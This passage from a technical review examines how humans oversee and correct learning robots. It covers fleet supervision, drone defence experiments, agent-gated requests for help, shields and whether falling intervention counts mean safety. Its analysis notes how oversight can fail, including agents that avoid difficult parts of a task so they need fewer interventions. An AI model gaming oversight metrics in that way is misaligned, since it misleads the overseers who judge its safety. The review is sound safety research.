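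*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to share a few supervisors among many robots. A program gives each robot a priority and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest priorities. The researchers measured the robots' reward relative to the human time used. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 scripted supervisors, their best rule for setting priorities scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

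That rule mostly sends supervisors to robots that have already failed, then to uncertain robots, and then to robots at risk of failing. This makes sense when a failed robot sits idle until someone resets it. An overseer trying to prevent crashes would need to help the robots at risk first. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the rule also led to more failures, possibly because quickly resetting the robots gave them more chances to fail.

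In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the rule's advantage was small. The robots in these experiments worked separately, so they couldn't endanger one another.

Software can reduce the operator's work in other ways. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes programs that recommend actions to the operator. It warns that a program may give poor advice if it assumes that the robots never malfunction. In *IIFL* (2023), the program that assigns people to robots relies on signals from the robots, because people can't watch a large fleet and decide which robots to help.

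### Defending an airport with five drones

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) tested human corrections on a team of five simulated drones defending an airport against one enemy drone. The team wins if one of its drones gets within 10 m of the enemy and disables it before it reaches a restricted zone.

Each defender observes its position relative to the enemy and the zone, but not the other defenders. At each step it turns one way or the other. The defenders receive 1 for stopping the enemy, −1 if it gets through, and small rewards for getting closer to it.

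A person can take over any drone by selecting it and setting waypoints on a map. The drone flies to the waypoints while the others continue on their own. The person can also pause the simulation, which isn't possible with real drones.

**How the drones learned.** The drones used a dueling double deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning. It has no actor, so the results don't show how actor-critic training would respond to the same corrections. Human data made up 30 percent of each training batch. On those steps, training also minimised:

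max over actions of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, human's action)

The margin is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the human turned left, and the network rates left at 1.0 and right at 0.5. The loss is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once the network rates left at least 0.8 higher than right.

In the harder of two scenarios, the researchers compared three sets of 500 winning episodes, which came from people controlling all the drones, a trained agent, and people correcting a trained agent. With the corrected episodes, new agents reached over 80 percent success within 1,000 training episodes. Without any help, they needed 5,000 or more, although the researchers report 3,500 elsewhere in the paper. People in full control won 64 percent of the time.

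The 1,000 episodes don't include the training of the agent that people corrected, so the method doesn't reduce total training by a factor of five. The comparison with the trained agent's own episodes is fairer, since those also depended on earlier training. New agents learned significantly faster from the corrected episodes than from the trained agent's own, so the corrections evidently helped.

Islam and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the corrected episodes, which covered 4,116 more distinct positions than the trained agent's episodes and 2,761 more than those under full human control. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test variety separately from other differences. They also kept only winning episodes, so the agents had no examples of corrections that failed.

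Eleven participants completed a workload survey after controlling all the drones and again after correcting a trained team. They rated six aspects of the work from 1 to 21. Participants reported significantly less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the team, and they rated their own performance higher. Physical demand did not differ significantly.

But every participant did full control first and correction second. About 80 percent had no previous experience with drone control or defence strategy, so practice may have made the second round easier. A study that varied the order could separate the effect of practice from the effect of the control method. The survey also compared correction with controlling every drone, not with leaving the trained team alone, so it doesn't show how much work the corrections added.

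### Corrections at different levels of a team

Arabneydi and colleagues studied a similar defence task with a system that divides decisions into three layers. A human supervisor at the top can override the layers below. The middle layer assigns each defending drone an enemy, which in these experiments was always the closest one. The bottom layer steers each drone towards its enemy.

The bottom layer uses the actor-critic method with separate human and AI buffers. Its input is the enemy's position relative to the drone, and its output is a speed and a direction. Neither the input nor the output changes with the size of the team, so the same policy can control five drones or fifty.

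For each drone, the software keeps a list of controllers in order of priority. A human's command replaces the learned policy's command for that drone, so the human can stop a dangerous action if they notice it in time.

The researchers trained the policy for 1,000 trials and repeated this ten times. The training advice came from two scripted overseers, a hand-written algorithm and a trained agent.

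| Advice during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% | Faster learning and more wins than without advice |
| 20% | More wins than with 10%, and less variation between runs |
| 100% | Poor performance in new situations, and high sensitivity to the training setup |

With 100 percent advice, the agent only copied the overseer and never learned from its own attempts. These results support using some advice but don't identify the best amount, since the researchers tested no amounts between 20 and 100 percent. In a simpler version of their own task, Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between batches with 30, 50 and 70 percent demonstrations from a trained agent, but having more demonstrations to draw on helped.

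In the overload attack, 50 defenders trained with 20 percent advice stopped 100 enemy drones. The training advice came from programs, not people, so the result mainly shows that the learned policy works in a large team. Arabneydi and colleagues nevertheless present it as a success for human-AI cooperation, since no person could control so many drones in real time.

The decoy attack shows more clearly what a person can contribute. Three enemies attacked five defenders, and the two closest enemies were decoys for the third. The defenders went after the decoys and lost. They won when a human expert helped direct them. The expert could see that the closest enemy wasn't the most dangerous, which the assignment rule couldn't account for. This was a demonstration with one expert, so it doesn't show how often people would recognise such an attack.

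Neither airport study addresses collisions between defenders. The learned policies don't observe their teammates, and the rewards don't penalize hitting them. With the closest-enemy rule, several drones may converge on the same target. Avoiding a collision would then depend on an overseer noticing the danger or a shield preventing it.

### Feedback on one agent or on a group

A person can also rate a team after watching it, but a single rating doesn't show which agent behaved badly. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore let an evaluator mark each agent as good or poor. They tested this on five simulated boats defending an island against five attackers.

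If the evaluator marks two of the five boats as poor, each of the three good boats ranks above each poor one, so one episode provides six comparisons. A reward network learns to give the good boats higher scores, using the same kind of formula as Pref-GUIDE. The program then adds these scores to the original reward and trains the boats for another 10 million steps, the first 2 million of which are a critic warm-up.

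The researchers compared this with feedback on the whole team, using three criteria. The middle columns show how accurately the reward network predicted the evaluator's preferences. The last column shows how far the boats' behaviour satisfied each criterion before and after further training with feedback on individual boats.

| Criterion | Accuracy, team feedback | Accuracy, individual feedback | Behaviour before and after |
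|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside a set area | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% |
| Not crossing another boat's path dangerously | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% |
| Each boat taking a different attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% |

Feedback on individual boats helped most when the problem involved several boats. But even a network that recognised dangerous crossings almost perfectly improved the boats' behaviour only slightly. Strengthening the feedback reward doesn't easily fix this, because at a high enough weight the boats stopped defending the island successfully at all.

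A program written by ChatGPT assigned the labels using fixed rules. When the researchers made 10 percent of the labels wrong, accuracy on dangerous crossings fell only to 95 percent. Human mistakes may lower accuracy more if they follow a pattern, such as often blaming the wrong boat.

*HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) let a person reorganise a team of trained agents as they played battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents had learned to divide themselves into groups during training. During play, the program prompted the person for help when its value estimates varied unusually widely within or between groups.

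The person then proposed new groups and actions. A critic compared the proposed groups with the current ones, and the person could try again if the critic didn't rate the proposal higher. People without expertise could contribute because the critic could filter out weak suggestions.

In a battle of five soldiers against six, the win rate rose from 65.6 to 100 percent. It reached 100 percent on all six maps, with human help on less than a quarter of the steps. But the person supplied actions as well as groups, so the results don't show how much the regrouping contributed.

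This kind of check would be risky for an emergency stop. A critic trained to predict wins might reject a correction that prevents a collision but makes winning less likely. An overseer's veto should therefore take effect without the critic's approval.

### Which methods stop dangerous actions

*Human feedback reinforcement learning for multiple agent systems online safe consensus control* (2026) explicitly aims to make consensus control safe. In consensus control, agents coordinate until they agree on something, such as a common speed or heading. The method trains an actor and a critic with online human interaction, and the paper includes a proof that learning converges. In tests with static obstacles, the method was safer than those it was compared with. Static obstacles are a limited test for a team because they don't react to the agents.

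The table shows what each approach does about a dangerous action.

| Approach | Effect on a dangerous action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shield for joint actions | Replaces it before it takes effect | Safety proof, no human overseer |
| Human priority over a drone's controller | Replaces it if the human notices in time | Wins in simulated airport defence |
| Safe consensus control | Trains the agents to avoid it | Convergence proof, tests with static obstacles |
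| Safe interruptibility for several agents | Doesn't stop it, but keeps interruptions from distorting what the agents learn | Proofs for agents with value tables |
| Feedback on individual agents | Makes it less likely in later episodes | Simulated boats with scripted labels |
| Regrouping advice | Isn't designed to stop it | Win rates in a computer game |

The airport experiments tested whether human priority raised the win rate, not whether it prevented accidents, so they don't show how many dangerous actions a person would catch. A team could combine this priority with a shield. The shield would check every pair of drones for collisions, which a person can't do, while the person looked for threats that the shield's model doesn't cover, such as the decoy attack. The person's commands would also have to pass through the shield, since a waypoint that saves one drone may send it into another's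 path.

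## Deciding when to call on the human

An operator in charge of ten drones misses some calls for help, and even one agent is tiring to watch for hours. Researchers have therefore tried to relieve the person of deciding when to intervene. There are three main arrangements:

- **Human-gated:** a person watches throughout and takes over when they see fit, as in HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL.
- **Agent-gated**, or robot-gated: the agent works unwatched and calls the person when a rule tells it to.
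- **Model-gated:** a separate program steps in and supplies the correction itself. A blocker trained on a human's vetoes is a simple example.

Each arrangement can miss a danger or intervene needlessly. Any harm from a missed danger falls on the people and objects near the robot, whoever missed it, while a needless intervention burdens different parties.

| Who decides | Typical cause of a miss | Who pays for a needless intervention |
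|---|---|---|
| The watching human | Fatigue or a slow reaction | The human, in effort |
| The agent | A danger the asking rule doesn't cover | The human, who has to break off other work |
| A separate model | A situation unlike its training data | The robot, in lost practice |

An agent also has to call for help early enough for the human to respond. A person who needs five seconds to look up from other work and understand the situation needs 60 m of warning to stop a drone flying at 10 m/s, three times as much as one who reacts in one second. Most of the experiments below use robot arms, which can stop and wait for an answer.

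### Calls within a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the person choose roughly how often the agent may call. The agent learns by imitation and asks for help in two kinds of state:

- **Novel states.** The program trains several policies on different samples of the human's data. If their proposed actions vary widely, the state is probably unlike anything in the data.
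- **Risky states.** A critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will complete the task, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. This can detect a familiar but difficult moment, such as threading a ring over a peg.

With a budget of 1 percent, the program sets each threshold at the level that only 1 percent of past states exceed. Because novelty and risk have separate thresholds, the share of states that exceed at least one can approach 2 percent, and in the ring task it was 1.94 percent. Control returns to the agent once its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for past states. This stricter risk limit keeps control from switching back and forth.

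The budget depends on how much time the person has, not on how much danger there is, so even if a tenth of all states are risky, the program calls on the person only in about the riskiest hundredth. Risk here means failing the task, so a drone that would clip a pedestrian but still reach its destination counts as low-risk.

In the simulated ring task, the trained agent succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Without either the novelty rule or the risk rule, it succeeded in 49. During training it needed fewer interventions per episode than HG-DAgger (0.88 against 1.49), but more steps of human control (43.6 against 20.3). Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as:

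B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of interventions, I is their average length and L is the number of steps lost in each switch. With these figures, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out the time HG-DAgger's overseer spends watching.

Having robots call the human showed a clearer advantage when one person supervised several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game between calls. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session. When the same people watched all three robots and had no game to play, the robots completed 5.1. Under an older rule, a robot calls when it predicts that the human would act differently. This rule interrupted people 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the robots completed only 3.0 tasks, fewer than when people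 watched them constantly.

### Calls when the reward is uncertain

Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, studied a simpler problem called a contextual bandit, in which each decision stands alone. For example, a program might choose treatments for a series of patients, where one patient's treatment has no effect on the next patient. For each decision, the program goes through these steps:

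1. It uses every reward formula that fits the data so far to find the highest and lowest plausible reward of each action.
2. It selects the action with the highest plausible reward.
3. If the highest and lowest plausible rewards of that action differ by at least Δ, it asks an expert to choose. Otherwise, it acts alone.

Suppose Δ is 0.5, treatment A is worth between 0.3 and 0.9, and treatment B is worth between 0.6 and 0.7. The program selects A, but the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 is larger than Δ, so it asks the human. Later, the range for A narrows to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the program chooses A by itself. A is now worth at least 0.6, and neither treatment can be worth more than 0.8, so the program loses at most 0.2. In general, an action that the program takes alone is at most Δ worse than the best one, as long as the true reward formula is among those it considers.

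The number of questions has an upper limit proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ can quadruple it. The limit grows only slowly with the number of decisions.

The experiments used simulated experts and about 300 decisions each. On artificial data, a version of the program that learned only which action the expert chose stopped asking after about 100 decisions. Versions that also received information about rewards stopped after fewer than 30. But when the expert supplied the actions, the program collected less total reward than one that never asked, because the expert often chose badly. Asking worked better on data about heart disease, medical images and picking up food. In the two medical data sets, the expert was always right, which made asking more worthwhile.

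Su and colleagues describe the program's own actions as always safe, but their guarantee limits only the loss of average reward. A treatment that helps almost everyone and kills one patient in a thousand could have an average reward within Δ of the best. The proof also assumes that a linear formula describes the rewards, and such formulas fit the real data poorly. In a task with many steps, small losses could add up.

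### Learning from people when to call

An agent can also be certain and wrong. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from the driving simulator MetaDrive, in which the car in front suddenly turns right. The human thought an intervention was necessary, but a rule based on disagreement between policies did not trigger one. The same rule later triggered a request for help on a bend that a more proficient agent could already handle.

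Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, starts with human-gated training and learns to predict when the person would intervene. A critic learns to rate the human's action at −1 and the agent's at +1 if the two differ enough. The agent calls on the human when its proposed action has a high rating. As the agent learns to act like the human, the ratings fall and it calls less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. A critic trained this way could also learn the person's blind spots.

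People may judge a call more accurately afterwards than they can spot a danger in real time. This is the idea behind agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), which Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, describe as follows:

1. A gating program estimates the long-term value of calling the human and of leaving the agent in control. It calls if the first is higher.
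2. The human marks whether the call was justified and steers for a fixed number of steps.
3. The human then compares this stretch of steering with their previous one. A reward network learns from the comparisons.
4. The gating program's reward combines the human's verdict on the call with the reward network's score.
5. The agent is penalised for the step before each call, much as in RLIF, and doesn't learn from the human's steering.

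The human judges only the calls that the gating program makes, so they can correct a needless call but never directly mark a danger that the program missed.

Students with little or no experience with MetaDrive tested AGSA, with random delays and changes of speed to imitate remote control. AGSA involved them on 39.5 percent of steps, and its cars succeeded in 40 percent of tests. With RLIF and PVP, people watched every step, but the success rates were 19 and 17 percent.

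Participants rated the concentration that AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for RLIF and 4.5 for PVP. They also felt less anxious, which Xue and colleagues attribute to their no longer being directly responsible for safety violations. On a real road, that responsibility would presumably pass to whoever decided to rely on the gating program.

### UniIntervene and stalled progress

Deng and colleagues designed UniIntervene for robot arms that are doing no harm but getting nowhere. It works as follows:

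1. Before training begins, a value model learns from recordings. Its target rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful run and stays at 0 in a failed one.
2. During training, the program predicts what the proposed action will lead to and tracks the estimated value V over the last eight steps.
3. It calculates how far recent progress has fallen short of 0.005 per step, and intervenes if the shortfall R is positive.
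4. It searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries for the one that began in the most similar situation. The state in which that recovery ended becomes the target.
5. A recovery policy steers the arm towards the target.
6. A human can still take over if the situation looks unsafe or unfamiliar.

The shortfall is:

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ(0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, and the sum covers eight steps. If V has stayed at 0.3, R is about 0.02, so the program intervenes. If V has risen by 0.01 per step to 0.3, R is about −0.02, so the agent stays in control.

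The five tasks were picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Average success was 88 percent, compared with 81 percent for HIL-SERL. With 100 test episodes per method, that difference could be due to chance. The drop of more than half in human control is more convincing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the program may intervene too early or too late if its value estimates are poor, and that its memory may not cover new kinds of failure.

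### AutoSERL and training without a person at the controls

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the human's interventions with fixed rules based on a single demonstration. Their method, AutoSERL, has three rules:

- If the arm is more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the program moves it to the nearest point, unless that point lies behind it.
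- If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the agent completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all further help.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, including inserting a plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. It took no longer than HIL-SERL on five of them. On the spoon task, it took 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL.

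The main tests always started from the same position, which suits a method that follows one path. A person still labelled the outcomes as success or failure. Without the second rule, the robot did worse than with no interventions, because the first rule could guide it into positions where it was about to get stuck. The demonstrated path stays a safe distance from fixed obstacles, but these rules don't detect a person who steps into the path.

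### UniIntervene++ and the human as a backstop

UniIntervene's recovery policy doesn't change as the agent improves, but *UniIntervene++*, published in October 2026, learns how to share control during training. A scheduler chooses among the agent's policy, a program that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program called CodePolicy. CodePolicy combines ready-made movements and can, for example, reopen the gripper after it has closed without grasping anything.

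The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each use of a helper program. It must periodically leave the agent unassisted for a while to measure the agent's current skill. These unassisted periods get longer if the agent keeps making enough progress without straying from the demonstrated path.

The researchers compared four methods on five tasks, three of which also appeared in the UniIntervene experiments. The other two were moving a ring and inserting a USB plug.

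| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL needed people here because its rules couldn't handle every failure. When the gripper missed the ring, the program moved the arm back to the demonstrated path but didn't try to grasp the ring again.

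UniIntervene++ reduced human control to almost nothing, but programs or people still controlled the robot for 56 percent of training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. On the ring task, the agent's own share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 percent. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried removing CodePolicy. Some of the human work therefore presumably moved into preparing that program, and the intervention rate doesn't include this work.

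The 0.77 percent rate of human control also leaves out time spent watching. In an hour of training, a person would be in control for about 28 seconds, but someone would have to watch for the rest of the hour to stop dangerous actions. Long waits slow people's reactions, so a person who rarely has to step in may also do so less reliably.

### Does a falling count mean a safer agent?

The number of interventions depends on the overseer as well as the agent. The table gives hourly figures for three situations, assuming an overseer who catches some share of the dangers and sometimes intervenes needlessly.

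| Situation | Dangers | Share caught | Needless interventions | All interventions | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20 | 95% | 10 | 29 | 1 |
| The agent improves | 5 | 95% | 10 | 15 | 0.25 |
| The human tires | 20 | 50% | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The count falls by about half in both of the later situations, but a tired human misses 40 times as many dangers as an alert human overseeing a better agent. A program that misses half the dangers would have the same effect as the tired human.

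The number of interventions can also fall because the agent avoids the difficult part of its task. A drone that stays in an open field needs few interventions, but this is weak evidence of how it would fly between buildings. An intervention penalty encourages such avoidance. With AutoSERL, the count drops to zero when the program switches off its help, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The share of steps that people control can vary widely, even for the same method and task. When HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard in the UniIntervene experiments, people controlled 30.5 percent of steps. In the UniIntervene++ experiments, with the same type of arm and hand controller, they controlled 63.1 percent. The success rate was 85 percent both times.

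Xue and colleagues test this more directly, because they recorded a safety cost during training for collisions and for leaving the road. Each method in the table trained for 20,000 steps, and the human steps include time spent watching.

| Method | When the human takes over | Human steps | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA | The learned gating program calls | 7,900 | 51 |
| Failure detection | A model predicts that a human would intervene | 9,400 | 66 |
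| BCVA | The estimated chance of success is low | 12,900 | 74 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Several policies disagree | 17,300 | 55 |
| RLIF | The watching human decides | 20,000 | 63 |
| PVP | The watching human decides | 20,000 | 64 |

Across these six methods, the amount of human involvement had almost no relation to the safety cost. AGSA had the lowest human involvement and safety cost, but failure detection used about half as many human steps as EnsembleDAgger and had a higher safety cost. Oversight still mattered, since an imitation method trained without human intervention had a safety cost of about 13 per thousand steps, compared with 2.6 for AGSA.

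A count of harm can also mislead if the agent does very little. In the final tests, the same imitation method had the lowest safety cost per episode, 1.3, but it never completed a route. Xue and colleagues attribute the low cost mainly to its poor driving, which cut its episodes short. AGSA had a higher cost than RLIF, 5.8 compared with 3.9, but its cars also earned more reward. Per 100 points of reward, AGSA and RLIF had almost the same cost, 2.2 and 2.3.

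### Lack of progress and danger

A program that detects stalled progress can miss danger. Suppose a drone is flying towards its destination and a cable hangs across the route. The drone's estimated progress rises steadily until it hits the cable, so UniIntervene's rule gives no warning. If the drone instead hovers to let a pedestrian pass, its progress stalls, and a recovery policy might push it forward.

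Li and colleagues' safety critic detects danger instead. They measured harm directly, by counting the spills, broken objects and other failures that a person had to deal with on a real robot, and found fewer of them. Task performance also rose by 11.3 percent on average, so preventing these failures didn't hold back learning.

Deng and colleagues tested a version of this method in the UniIntervene experiments. It reduced human control by less than UniIntervene did, and average success fell from 81 to 77 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, the failure predictor scored 0.33 with the memory module and 0.25 with the towel. UniIntervene's training labels mark stalled progress, so if the researchers used similar labels for this test, the low scores don't show that the predictor missed danger.

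Apart from Li and colleagues, only Xue and colleagues measured harm directly, and they did so in simulation. ThriftyDAgger's main results are success rates and human effort, and MixUCB's are rewards and numbers of questions. The experiments with UniIntervene, UniIntervene++ and AutoSERL measured success and either human control or training time. These three systems may well have prevented some accidents, but their results don't show how many accidents happened or how many the human had to prevent.
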